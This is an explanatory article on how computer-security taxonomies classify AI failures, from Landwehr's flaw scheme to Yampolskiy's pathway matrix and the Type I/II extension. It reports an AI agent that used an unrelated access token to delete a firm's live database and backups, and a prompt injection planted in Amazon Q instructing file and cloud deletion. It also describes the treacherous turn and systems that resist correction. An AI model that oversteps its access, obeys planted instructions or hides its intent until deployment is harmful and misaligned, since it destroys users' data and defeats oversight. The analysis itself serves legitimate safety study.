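# Cybersecurity-based taxonomies of AI safety risk: accidents, attacks, misuse and autonomous systems

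## What did AI safety take from computer security?

Cybersecurity-based taxonomies of AI risk use ideas from computer security to classify the ways AI systems cause harm. They sort failures by cause: who or what brought the failure about, whether anyone intended it, when the cause entered the system, and what an attacker would have had to know and be able to do. Other classifications sort AI risks by the kind of harm or its severity. Sorting by cause is useful because the cause of a failure largely determines which defence could have prevented it.

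Security researchers began cataloguing flaws in operating systems in the 1970s. AI safety, the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, took a vocabulary from them and a short list of questions to ask about every case. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix, an early AI scheme of this kind, classifies cases by two of those questions, cause and time of origin.

When an AI coding assistant deletes a company's live customer database, the cause may be an accident, meaning harm that no one intended. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, often over many steps) deleted the database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes car rental software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the founder's account that the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token,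 which works as a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage that held live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, though the cloud provider, Railway, says it later restored the data.

The same deletion could have been an attack, a deliberate act that makes an AI system behave against the wishes of its rightful operator or user. In July 2025 an intruder slipped malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, and it reached customers in an ordinary release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the intruder had obtained a token with broader permissions than it should have had. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes the planted text, which instructed the assistant to delete local files and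 cloud resources as part of a "cleaning" job. This was an attempt at prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A syntax error kept the code from running.

Or an employee with a grudge might have ordered the deletion. That would be misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to harm others, whether or not the system malfunctions. A US Department of Justice case is similar, except that a person allegedly did the deleting. The indictment alleges that a contractor wiped about 96 databases of US government information and, about a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

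The differences between these cases matter to the people who have to prevent the next one, even if customers who cannot find their bookings would not notice them. A confirmation prompt that a human had to answer might well have saved the PocketOS database, but it would not slow down a vengeful employee, who would answer yes. Narrower permissions on the token and a check on what went into the release would each have helped Amazon.

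### The basic terms

Two engineering fields, dependability and security, supplied most of the vocabulary. Dependability, the older of the two, is about keeping systems working when parts break or people make mistakes, while security deals with people who want the system to fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, combined the two in 2004. By then, dependability researchers had realised that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem, and security researchers had realised that they had focused too narrowly on secrecy. In slides for a congress talk, *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell cite a 2003 Ernst & Young survey in which 81 per cent of faults were non-malicious and 19 per cent were malicious.

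Their definitions start from the outside of a system and work inwards. A **failure** is a departure from correct service that a user can observe. An **error** is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying a fault therefore takes judgement, and two investigators may stop at different points as they trace the same failure back.

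A **vulnerability** is an internal fault that lets something outside the system harm it, whether or not that thing is hostile. Avizienis and colleagues compare a burglar who gets in through a software flaw with a burst of radiation that gets in through poor shielding, and they see no difference in structure. The PocketOS and Amazon cases support this view. Each involved a token that gave too much access and was within reach of someone or something that should not have used it, though one led to an accident and the other to an attack.

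Security, in this vocabulary, combines three properties. **Confidentiality** means no one learns information without authorisation. **Integrity** means no one alters the system or its data without authorisation. **Availability** means the system is ready for authorised users. As far as the published account shows, the PocketOS deletion damaged integrity and availability but not confidentiality. **Safety** is a separate property, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can therefore be secure but unsafe if it causes catastrophic harm without anyone having broken in.

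Security analysts use two more terms to assess risks before any failure has happened. A **threat model** describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For Amazon's assistant, it might describe someone who wants to destroy customers' data, can read the public source code and has obtained one misconfigured token. The **attack surface** is every point where an outsider can influence the system. For a coding assistant, that includes the chat window, the repository its updates come from and any files it reads while it works.

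### How, when and where a flaw gets in

The first attempts at computer security followed a routine called "penetrate and patch", in which analysts searched for flaws, fixed them, and found more. Two American projects in the mid-1970s tried to draw general lessons from the flaws. RISOS, at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories, sorted operating system flaws into seven categories and described 17 actual examples. The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, but never published the collection, which no longer exists.

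In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994), Landwehr, Bull and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory documented 50 flaws from the open literature to leave a record that others could use. They classified every flaw three times, by how it entered the system, by when it entered, and by where in the system it showed itself.

Flaws fall into three categories based on how they got in, including inadvertent and malicious flaws. An inadvertent flaw is an ordinary bug, such as a program failing to check its input or giving a user a file that still contains someone else's deleted data. A malicious flaw is one that somebody planted. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a programmer who adds a few characters to the line of a cash machine's code that compares the customer's PIN with the one on the card, so that the machine also accepts 9999 for every account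 at the bank.

Some flaws are intentional but not malicious, which places them between accidental flaws and sabotage. For example, a programmer might deliberately add a remote debugging feature that also lets intruders bypass the normal checks. Landwehr and colleagues also put covert channels in this class. These are paths that can leak information although nobody designed them to carry it. One program might, for instance, signal to another by slowing down a resource they share. Somebody chose to share the resource, though not to create the leak, and some leaks of this kind come with functions the system needs.

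The question of when a flaw got in has five answers, from the writing of the specification to the daily running of the finished system. Of the 50 flaws, 22 arose in requirements, specification or design, 15 in source code (the program as people write it), 1 in object code (the machine-readable translation), 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. Landwehr and colleagues suggest plotting the answers to one question against those to another, and their case lists give this result:

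| When the flaw entered | Inadvertent | Intentional, non-malicious | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, specification or design | 16 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| Source code | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Object code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Operation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **32** | **8** | **10** | **50** |

All ten malicious flaws in the table came in through object code or during operation, and none of the other forty did. Saboteurs may also have planted flaws in source code that nobody caught, in which case the table would look much the same. Most of the malicious cases are viruses, which are easier to notice than a well-hidden trapdoor because they spread. Still, there is some reason to think saboteurs find specifications and source code harder targets, since many people review a specification, whereas object code is nearly unreadable and so a good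 place to hide things.

Landwehr and colleagues wrote that they "make no strong claims" about how flaws are distributed in general. Their cases were published and fairly old, came mostly from operating systems, and were chosen for variety. The 32 inadvertent flaws are therefore no evidence that about two thirds of all security flaws are inadvertent.

Landwehr and colleagues put the split by intention first in their scheme because they wanted better data to help organisations decide which security measures to spend money on. If most flaws are accidental, an organisation should spend its money on testing and on code review, in which a second programmer reads the first one's code. Much of the software released in 1994 had no such review. If the serious flaws are mostly sabotage, testing and review do much less good, because a saboteur who knows that a colleague will read the code can disguise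 the flaw or put it where they expect nobody to look. Landwehr and colleagues would then look instead to hiring more trustworthy programmers, scanning for viruses, and penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in.

### From fault to failure

Landwehr also co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy with three others. It extends the 1994 scheme to include hardware breakdowns, natural events, and the way a fault leads to harm.

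A fault can lead to a failure in steps. For example, a program might copy a customer's name into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the name's length, a fault called an unchecked buffer. The fault is dormant while everyone types short names. A very long name activates it, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. The program now contains an error, meaning a wrong value, but users can't notice anything yet. They never will if the program replaces that value before reading it or never reads it again. If the program does use the value, the error spreads to other values and may reach the program's output, at which point the program has failed. Another system that relies on the output then receives a wrong input, which is an external fault for that system, and the chain starts again there.

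The same steps describe the PocketOS deletion. The agent's failure was sending a destructive command that nobody wanted, and that command was an external fault for Railway's systems. Their vulnerability was that they carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. The data loss then affected car rental firms, where some staff had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. A defender could have stopped this sequence at any step, and showing that is much of the reason for describing incidents this way.

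Sometimes the fault is in the specification. A system may do exactly what its specification requires and still produce a result its users find unacceptable. Avizienis and colleagues count this as a failure too. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

They classify the faults at the start of the chain from eight viewpoints, each with two options. The table applies all eight to two faults they discuss, the unchecked buffer and an exploit, which is a script that an intruder uses to take advantage of the buffer.

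| Viewpoint | Options | Unchecked buffer | Intruder's exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development or operational | development | operational |
| System boundary | internal or external | internal | external |
| Cause | natural or human-made | human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware or software | software | software |
| Objective | malicious or non-malicious | non-malicious | malicious |
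| Intent | deliberate or non-deliberate | non-deliberate | deliberate |
| Capability | accidental or incompetence | accidental | does not apply |
| Persistence | permanent or transient | permanent | transient |

A few of these entries required a judgment. The buffer fault is accidental if a competent programmer slipped and an incompetence fault if the programmer lacked the skill for the job, but the code looks the same in both cases. Avizienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court would have to decide after a serious loss. For the exploit, their article does not apply the question of intent to malicious faults, while their slides mark all such faults as deliberate. This difference is harmless because sabotage is always deliberate. The last entry follows *Threats to dependability*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides on the scheme, which classify a software intrusion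 attempt as transient and a virus as permanent because it stays.

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each. This gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they find only 31 likely. Most of the others are impossible. Objective, intent and capability don't apply to natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Capability doesn't apply to malicious faults either, and all faults from the development phase count as permanent.

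The 31 combinations fall into three groups. Development faults account for 11. Software and hardware each have four non-malicious kinds (a mistake or a bad decision, due to accident or incompetence) and one malicious kind, and hardware production defects are the eleventh. Natural faults during operation add 4, since they can be internal or external and permanent or transient. Human-made faults during operation add 16, eight in hardware and eight in software, and two of each eight are malicious. Avizienis and colleagues allow that further combinations may turn up.

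One of the missing combinations, internal software faults that arise during operation, matters for AI. The list treats all software faults that arise during operation as external, such as a user typing something wrong, an administrator setting a parameter badly or an intruder running an exploit. This assumes that the software itself adds no new faults after release, although old ones may come to light. The assumption is reasonable for a conventional program, which does what its code dictates, so any fault in it was there from the start.

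The scheme fits the PocketOS agent less well. The agent devised a plan as it ran to look for a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a storage volume, which no programmer had instructed it to do. An analyst can trace the plan to a development fault in the model's training or the design of the tool around it. Alternatively, the analyst can draw the system boundary around PocketOS's own software and treat the agent as an outside party that supplied a bad input. The scheme permits both readings, but they place the fault with different companies and suggest different repairs.

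### What a good taxonomy needs

A reliable taxonomy should have mutually exclusive categories, cover the whole field, and be repeatable, meaning that two people who classify the same case separately should agree. Security taxonomies have a poor record on all three, as their creators admit. Landwehr and colleagues say that they aimed for exclusive and exhaustive categories "where feasible", but that this was often out of reach at the finer levels and that they could not assure completeness. Two of the 50 flaws they classified appear twice in the classification by origin.

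Classification is also difficult because whether something is a flaw at all can depend on context. Landwehr and colleagues ask whether letting users install their own programs is a security flaw. It surely is on an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd.

Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) wrote in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* that existing schemes do not state clearly how to choose a category, so one fault can end up in several. They found the classes of Landwehr and colleagues too generic to use unambiguously. They wanted to build a database of Unix vulnerabilities, which required a clear category for each entry.

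Their own scheme first divides faults into coding faults, which programmers introduce during development, and emergent faults, which come from the software's installation or surroundings and can occur even when the software performs exactly as specified. An old version of the SunOS operating system had an emergent fault. Certain scripts ran with higher privileges than the user who started them, and a user could create a link to such a script and name the link "-i". The operating system passed that name to the program that interprets scripts, which correctly treated it as an instruction to open an interactive session. Each part met its specification, but together they let any user open a session that no one had meant to allow.

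Aslam and colleagues attached a list of yes-or-no questions to each category to make classification repeatable. A yes to any question puts the fault in that category. This is an improvement because a second person can check the answers, but the questions don't guarantee that a fault fits only one category, as one of their own examples shows. The Unix program xterm checked whether a user had permission to write to a log file, then opened the file. Between the two steps, the user could replace the file with a link to the system's password file, and xterm, running with an administrator's rights, would write there instead. Aslam and colleagues classify this as a synchronisation error because the flaw depends on a gap between two operations. But their list for access errors asks whether the fault involved writing to a file outside the subject's domain, and an analyst who thinks of the user as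 the subject could reasonably answer yes.

Matt Bishop and David Bailey turned this sort of observation into a general criticism in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, also from 1996. They examined the schemes of Landwehr and colleagues and of Aslam, as well as the two projects of the 1970s, and argued that none puts each flaw in exactly one class. A flaw's class depends on the level at which the analyst describes it, and on whether the description is from the perspective of the attacking process, the vulnerable program or the operating system.

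This criticism matters much more for counting flaws than for choosing a repair. The two correct labels for the xterm flaw each point to something worth fixing, but when flaws are counted, the totals partly reflect the habits of whoever sorted them. AI safety adopted the coarse division into slips, well-meant decisions and sabotage, which probably suffers less from this problem than the finer classes do.

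That division carries assumptions. Landwehr and colleagues remark that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, since it determines what data people record and which cases they treat as alike. In their own theory, only humans have intentions. They use "malicious code" only as shorthand for code that a person with malicious intent put there, and they say they do not wish "to endow programs with intentions".

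In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues used slightly looser wording. They defined intruders as malicious entities, "humans and other systems", and listed malicious software among their examples, alongside hackers and corrupt insiders. They were thinking of viruses and worms, which always have an author. An AI system that breaks into a computer without being asked has no such author, and neither the 1994 scheme nor the 2004 one has a class made for it.

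## How does Yampolskiy's matrix sort the ways AI becomes dangerous?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, included harm that starts with the AI system itself in his matrix. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he examined how an AI system becomes hazardous. He thought the familiar film plot, in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely way, and he surveyed the others. Later schemes build on his matrix, including the 2020 extension by Aliman and colleagues, which adds a division between two types of AI system.

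This pathway matrix sorts cases by when and why a system became dangerous. The timing is either before or after deployment (the system's release for use). The cause is either external, which covers deliberate acts, mistakes and the system's surroundings, or internal, which covers changes the system makes to itself. Yampolskiy gave each of the eight cells a letter, and the table adds an example to each.

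| | On purpose (external) | By mistake (external) | Environment (external) | Independently (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | a: sabotage during development | c: bugs and badly chosen goals | e: an AI that arrives complete from an unknown source | g: a simple AI that improves itself |
| **After deployment** | b: hacking, or orders to do harm | d: misread commands | f: a cosmic ray that flips a memory bit | h: a superhuman AI that removes its own safeguards |

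### The eight cells

Cell a contains weapons that militaries build to do damage and software that criminals build to commit crimes for them. It also contains sabotage, such as when a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access to unfinished software alters it, or when someone deliberately trains it on bad data.

Cell b covers systems that are safe at release but that somebody later makes dangerous. A user might lie to the system or order it to do something illegal. A hacker might reverse one sign in its fitness function, the formula that scores its performance, so that a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. Yampolskiy also imagines blackmailers threatening an AI that values its own existence, and activists releasing a dangerous AI from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

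Mistakes before deployment (cell c) include bugs in the code, badly weighted fitness functions and goals that leave out human safety. Designers may also fail to make a system accept correction, which makes their other mistakes harder to fix. Yampolskiy even includes systems that work exactly as their designers intended. If the Islamic State built an AI to enforce Sharia law and the West built one to enforce liberal democracy, each might see the other's AI as malevolent.

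After deployment (cell d), a system may misunderstand what people tell it. Yampolskiy's example is that "recognize speech using common sense" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". A user may also give a command without thinking it through. Even a system that only answers questions could become dangerous if it tried to obtain more computing power by any means.

The environment cells, e and f, cover more exotic cases. In cell e, people obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from extraterrestrials or an upload of an animal's mind. In cell f, a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect flips a bit in the hardware. If a single bit recorded whether the system was friendly, flipping it would make the system unfriendly. Yampolskiy considers this very unlikely but worth addressing because the probability is not zero.

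Cell g covers a "seed" AI that repeatedly rewrites itself into a more capable one, and may acquire its own goals and need ever more resources as it does. Yampolskiy says the line between before and after deployment is blurry for such systems, and suggests using g for the period before they surpass human intelligence and h for the period after. A superhuman system in cell h might discard its built-in friendliness as an irrational bias. It might also pass every test for years while waiting to take over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

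### Where the cells overlap

Yampolskiy concedes that most of these problems fit several cells, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur. For example, he attributes the reversed sign to a hacker, but when it happened at OpenAI the cause was a programming mistake, which belongs in cell c. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a code change reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

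Training data can have a similar effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Training it on 1,000 harmful examples from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. If a saboteur had supplied the examples, the case would belong in cell a. Reversed labels are also common without malicious intent, which again places them in cell c. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call them "ubiquitous" in human feedback. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, applied the matrix to machine learning and gave an example for cell f, a storage fault that inverts the sign of a number.

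This kind of overlap does little harm, because an investigator who finds out what happened can usually choose a cell, which suggests a fix. Access controls would keep out the hacker, while code review might catch the bug. Choosing is harder when one incident has several causes. In the Amazon Q case, an intruder planted malicious text on purpose, using a token that someone had mistakenly given too many permissions. It is also unclear whether the attack came before or after deployment, because customers were already using the product but the release that carried the text had not yet gone out.

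Cell d has its own timing problem. Yampolskiy defines the rows by when a system acquires its undesirable properties, but he begins cell d with bugs and design mistakes that were already in the system at release and had not been detected. In the terms used by Avizienis and colleagues, the fault arose before deployment and the failure came afterwards. Two analysts could therefore classify the same bug differently, putting it in c if they dated the fault or in d if they dated the failure.

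The "on purpose" column combines attacks with misuse. Cell b covers both a hacker who corrupts a system and an owner who orders it to commit a crime, though stronger access controls would stop only the hacker.

The environment column, by contrast, is nearly empty. Otjacques calls the cases in cell e futuristic and thinks those in cell f are very improbable. Yampolskiy's examples leave out most of what a working system encounters in its surroundings, such as strangers, documents and road signs. Otjacques discusses road signs, citing an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign under every test condition. He puts this in cell b because a person has to place the stickers. Snow on the sign might have a similar effect without anyone tampering with it. An analyst would then have to decide whether the cause was the snow (cell f) or a design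 that could not handle snow (cell c or d).

The "Independently" category is too broad. Yampolskiy defines internal causes as self-modifications that originate in the system, but cell h includes two cases that do not fit. One is IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad outside data. The other is a group of AI systems that are each safe alone but dangerous together, which can happen without any of them modifying itself. The PocketOS agent is also hard to place. It carried out a plan that nobody had given it, but it did not rewrite itself, so under the strict definition its case belongs with the mistakes.

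### Is deliberate design the most dangerous cause?

Yampolskiy's main argument is that the most important problem in AI safety is AI deliberately designed to be malevolent. Someone who sets out to build a dangerous AI can include every other kind of flaw, for example by leaving in bugs and choosing bad goals. He concludes that this type of AI is the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. He adds that critics often dismiss AI risk as a side effect that may never appear in real systems, and that this objection fails when the designer intends the AI to be dangerous.

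If a malicious designer can reproduce anything that an honest mistake could produce, then the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst mistake. It need not be much worse, however. If a superintelligent AI with carelessly chosen goals could already kill everyone, a malicious designer could do little more harm.

Importance also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. The matrix doesn't show this because, as Otjacques notes, it covers every pathway regardless of likelihood or severity. If a deliberate case did ten times as much harm as an accident, but accidents were a hundred times as common, accidents would do ten times as much harm in total. These figures are invented, and others would give the opposite result, so the argument needs real ones.

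A malicious designer also won't necessarily include everything they could. Most criminals want money and have no use for the greatest possible damage. And getting an advanced AI to adopt a particular evil goal is much the same technical problem as getting it to adopt a good one.

The claim about defence is more convincing, because saboteurs can hide a flaw from reviewers, as Landwehr and colleagues noted. But this does not show where safety researchers should put their effort. Yampolskiy writes that once AI is widespread, little could be done about the dangers in cells a and b. If he is right, researchers might achieve more by working on mistakes, which developers generally want to fix.

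### Must AI safety allow no failures at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that no attack gets past the safety mechanisms. (The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.)

Their reason is that a single failure of a superintelligent system may leave nobody to learn from it. People may lose money or privacy in an ordinary break-in, but the defenders can do better next time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker apply the stricter standard only to general AI, which can work across many domains. They consider failures of narrow AI, which is built for one domain, about as serious as cybersecurity failures.

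They also propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", according to which every security system will eventually fail. Despite its name, it is a generalisation from history. They cite picked locks, emptied bank vaults, escapes from high-security prisons and hacked computers, and they know of no safeguard that has never failed.

If both claims are true, AI safety cannot reach its goal. Suppose that a safety mechanism has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it is tested, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it survives n tests is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tests and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. A smaller constant chance of failure would only delay this decline.

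Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude that the best anyone can achieve is a "probabilistically safe system". They don't recommend a ban on general AI, even though they believe narrow AI could provide most of the benefits, because they see no way to enforce it. They expect cheaper hardware to put general AI within reach of small teams and lone inventors.

The claim that a failure will eventually happen assumes that the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of ever having a failure would be less than 1 in 500. Nobody has shown that the risk from advanced AI would fall like this, and it might rise if a system kept getting smarter. Still, the past failures of locks and prisons don't rule out such a decline.

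Another objection is that a safety mechanism can fail without causing a disaster if something else catches the failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made a similar point after investigating the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB treats errors as normal in a system still under development and says the danger depends on the layers of protection around that system. Uber had removed one such layer by having the Volvo test car's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active and found that the car would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

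Engineers already make this kind of argument in an assurance case, which states a claim about a system and supports it with evidence. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* notes that the argument can include possible causes of failure and what to do if a failure occurs. An assurance case suits most AI systems better than a demand for no failures. It is less reassuring for a superintelligent system that could defeat several layers of defense at once, which is the possibility that worried Yampolskiy and Spellchecker.

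Talk of attacks also fits poorly with the evidence in their paper, a list of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016 that leaves out failures "due to hacking or other intentional causes". The list therefore cannot show whether malevolent design is more dangerous than mistakes. They see an exponential trend in the list, but the evidence for it is weak because ten of the 16 cases date from 2015 and 2016, when there was more AI in use and more press coverage of it. The cases also range from a factory robot that killed a man to a Go program that lost a game.

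### The 2019 revision and the Uber crash

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, still described AI safety as an "extreme subset of cybersecurity", although most of the failures they classified were accidental or negligent. They extended the earlier work to four dimensions and gave each category within a dimension a short code.

| Dimension | Codes |
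|---|---|
| Consequences | CI (individual), CC (corporation) or CY (community), plus a letter for the type: P physical, M mental, E emotional, F financial, S social, C cultural |
| Agency | AA accidental, AN negligent, AI intentional, AM malicious |
| Preventability | PT trivially preventable, PS with some difficulty, PD with great difficulty, PU unpreventable |
| Lifecycle stage | LC concept, LD design, LE development, LT testing, LO operation, LG decommissioning |

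Agency here means human intention, so this version drops the columns for the environment and for AI acting independently. A failure is accidental if nobody foresaw it or could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. Intentional failures are deliberate but not malicious, much like the middle category that Landwehr and colleagues used in 1994. Scott and Yampolskiy's example is a launch party where Uber displayed its users' names and locations on a screen. Malicious failures include rental scooters that hackers altered to show obscene messages.

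Scott and Yampolskiy code the death of Elaine Herzberg as physical harm to an individual (CIP), through negligence (AN), preventable with some difficulty (PS), at the testing stage (LT). They relied on Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018), which relayed a report based on two anonymous sources. The sources said the software detected Herzberg but dismissed her as a false positive, because Uber had tuned it to ignore more objects for a smoother ride.

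The NTSB's findings, published later in 2019, were different. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone.

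The code CIP is uncontroversial, but a second classifier might add CCF, financial harm to a corporation. Scott and Yampolskiy gave CCF to a Tesla crash discussed in the same sentence. Uber also had costs, since it reportedly settled with Herzberg's family and pulled its self-driving cars out of Arizona.

AN is harder to defend. Scott and Yampolskiy define negligence as a failure to foresee, but Uber trained its operators to prepare for hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed an "anticipated" risk. Someone classifying the crash might choose the code AI instead, since Uber delayed the braking deliberately and for a harmless purpose, but Uber did not intend the crash. The scheme has no code for what lawyers would call recklessness, in which people foresee a danger, do not want it to happen and carry on anyway.

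It is also unclear whose conduct to classify. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Marc Green, a human factors specialist, objects in *Death By Uber 4* that anyone's attention would have lapsed after 72 routine trips around the same route. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first.

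The PS rating depends on the same choice. If prevention means the operator looking up, the crash was trivially preventable (PT). Leaving Volvo's braking on would have taken more work, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Keeping a person alert through months of uneventful driving may be harder still, which would suggest PD. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge "subjective variability" in how people judge preventability and agency.

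They make no such admission about the lifecycle stage, but LT is also debatable. They define this dimension as the stage at which a failure was introduced. The car was in testing when it hit Herzberg, but Uber had already designed the software without allowing for jaywalkers and built in the braking delay, so LD (design) fits the definition better. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 4*. Its automated classification, which uses an MIT scheme adapted from Yampolskiy's questions, labels the crash as unintentional, caused by the AI and "post-deployment". Uber still considered the car a prototype, but it was already driving on public roads.

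## What did the Type I and Type II extension change?

*Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), by Aliman, Elands, Yampolskiy and five colleagues, reworked the broad "Independently" category in Yampolskiy's pathway matrix, which the paper called a "cybersecurity-oriented" taxonomy. It kept the matrix's questions about cause and timing, but added a prior question about whether the system is capable of intending anything.

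They hoped this would help two groups of researchers understand each other, one worried about near-future AI and the other about far more capable AI later on. If both groups named the risks they meant, they could at least see when they were talking about different systems.

A **Type II system** can form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, including about itself ("what I could have done"), and can ask "what if" questions. A **Type I system** is any system without this set of abilities. Humans are Type II. Aliman and colleagues classed all AI of their day as Type I and treated Type II AI as hypothetical, though they knew of no physical law that rules it out.

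The type does not depend on how intelligent a system is or what it is made of. A superintelligent AI could be Type I, and Aliman and colleagues did not consider Type II systems inherently more dangerous. One of their Type I cases comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned of a superintelligent system running worldwide with badly chosen goals. Aliman and colleagues would worry even more if someone deliberately gave such a system harmful goals.

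### From eight cells to sixteen risks

Dividing the matrix by type gives six risks for Type I systems and ten for Type II.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| External, on purpose | Ia, IIa | Ib, IIb |
| External, by mistake | Ic, IIc | Id, IId |
| External, environment | Ie, IIe | If, IIf |
| Internal, on purpose | IIg | IIh |
| Internal, by mistake | IIi | IIj |

The letters a to f have the same meanings as in Yampolskiy's taxonomy. Risk IIb, for example, is an outsider's attack on a Type II AI, and the suggested defences include encrypting the AI's thought processes and passing laws to punish attackers. Risks IIg and IIh differ slightly from his cells g and h, because he did not require a system acting "independently" to be capable of intending its actions.

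Aliman and colleagues split the internal causes because a system that can do harm intentionally can also do it by mistake. They applied Yampolskiy's distinction between human sabotage and human error to Type II AI. For example, a Type II AI running a hospital pharmacy might send out a fatal dose. The case would be IIh if the AI meant to kill the patient and IIj if it misread the prescription. Investigators would need to know which, as they would with a human pharmacist.

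Another reason given for including a category for honest mistakes is psychological. People readily see machines as agents but are reluctant to think of them as fallible or vulnerable. Without this category, they might take every error by a Type II AI as hostile, and the resulting tension could make cooperation harder.

For Type I systems, Aliman and colleagues gave these examples:

| Risk | Type of cause | Examples |
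|---|---|---|
| Ia | Intentional malevolent design | Hazardous software, including in robots; intelligent combat drones; a global AI with extraordinary abilities in one domain |
| Ib | Malicious attack | Manipulated data; hacking, sabotage and corrupted models; inputs altered to cause errors or unethical results |
| Ic | Design-time mistake | Unaligned goals; instrumental goal convergence; side effects that designers did not fully consider |
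| Id | Operational failure | Misread commands; accidents with intelligent systems; bugs and systems that resist correction |
| Ie | Environment, before deployment | A Type I AI from an unknown source |
| If | Environment, after deployment | A flipped bit with side effects |

Instrumental goal convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as more resources. The extension puts bugs and resistance to correction under Id, so the timing problem in Yampolskiy's cell d remains.

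Aliman and colleagues agreed with Yampolskiy that malevolent design is the most important problem, and called it "drastically understudied". In a footnote, they added that researchers had recognised attacks (Ib) but had not studied them enough for intelligent systems in real-world environments, where the attack surface is wider. In a follow-up paper, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2021) reported that most known examples of Ib were demonstrations by security researchers, who had fooled person detectors, autonomous vehicles and other systems. They acknowledged that attackers might already be exploiting undisclosed flaws.

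### Can a Type I system betray anyone?

Yampolskiy placed Bostrom's "treacherous turn" in cell h, among the independent causes. Aliman and colleagues argue that betrayal requires intention, so a Type I system by definition cannot betray anyone. If one passed its tests and later turned on its users, people might perceive treachery, but the cause would be a human design mistake (Ic). They also classify instrumental convergence as a design mistake, arguing that developers must have given the system the necessary reasoning abilities.

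A Type II AI could betray people. The example is IIg, a pre-deployment risk, presumably because the AI would already intend to betray them before its release.

The classification is meant to keep responsibility with humans. Aliman and colleagues cite moral psychology findings that the more harm people associate with a machine, the more they see it as having acted intentionally. After a disaster with no obvious culprit, the public might blame the machine and overlook the people who built it.

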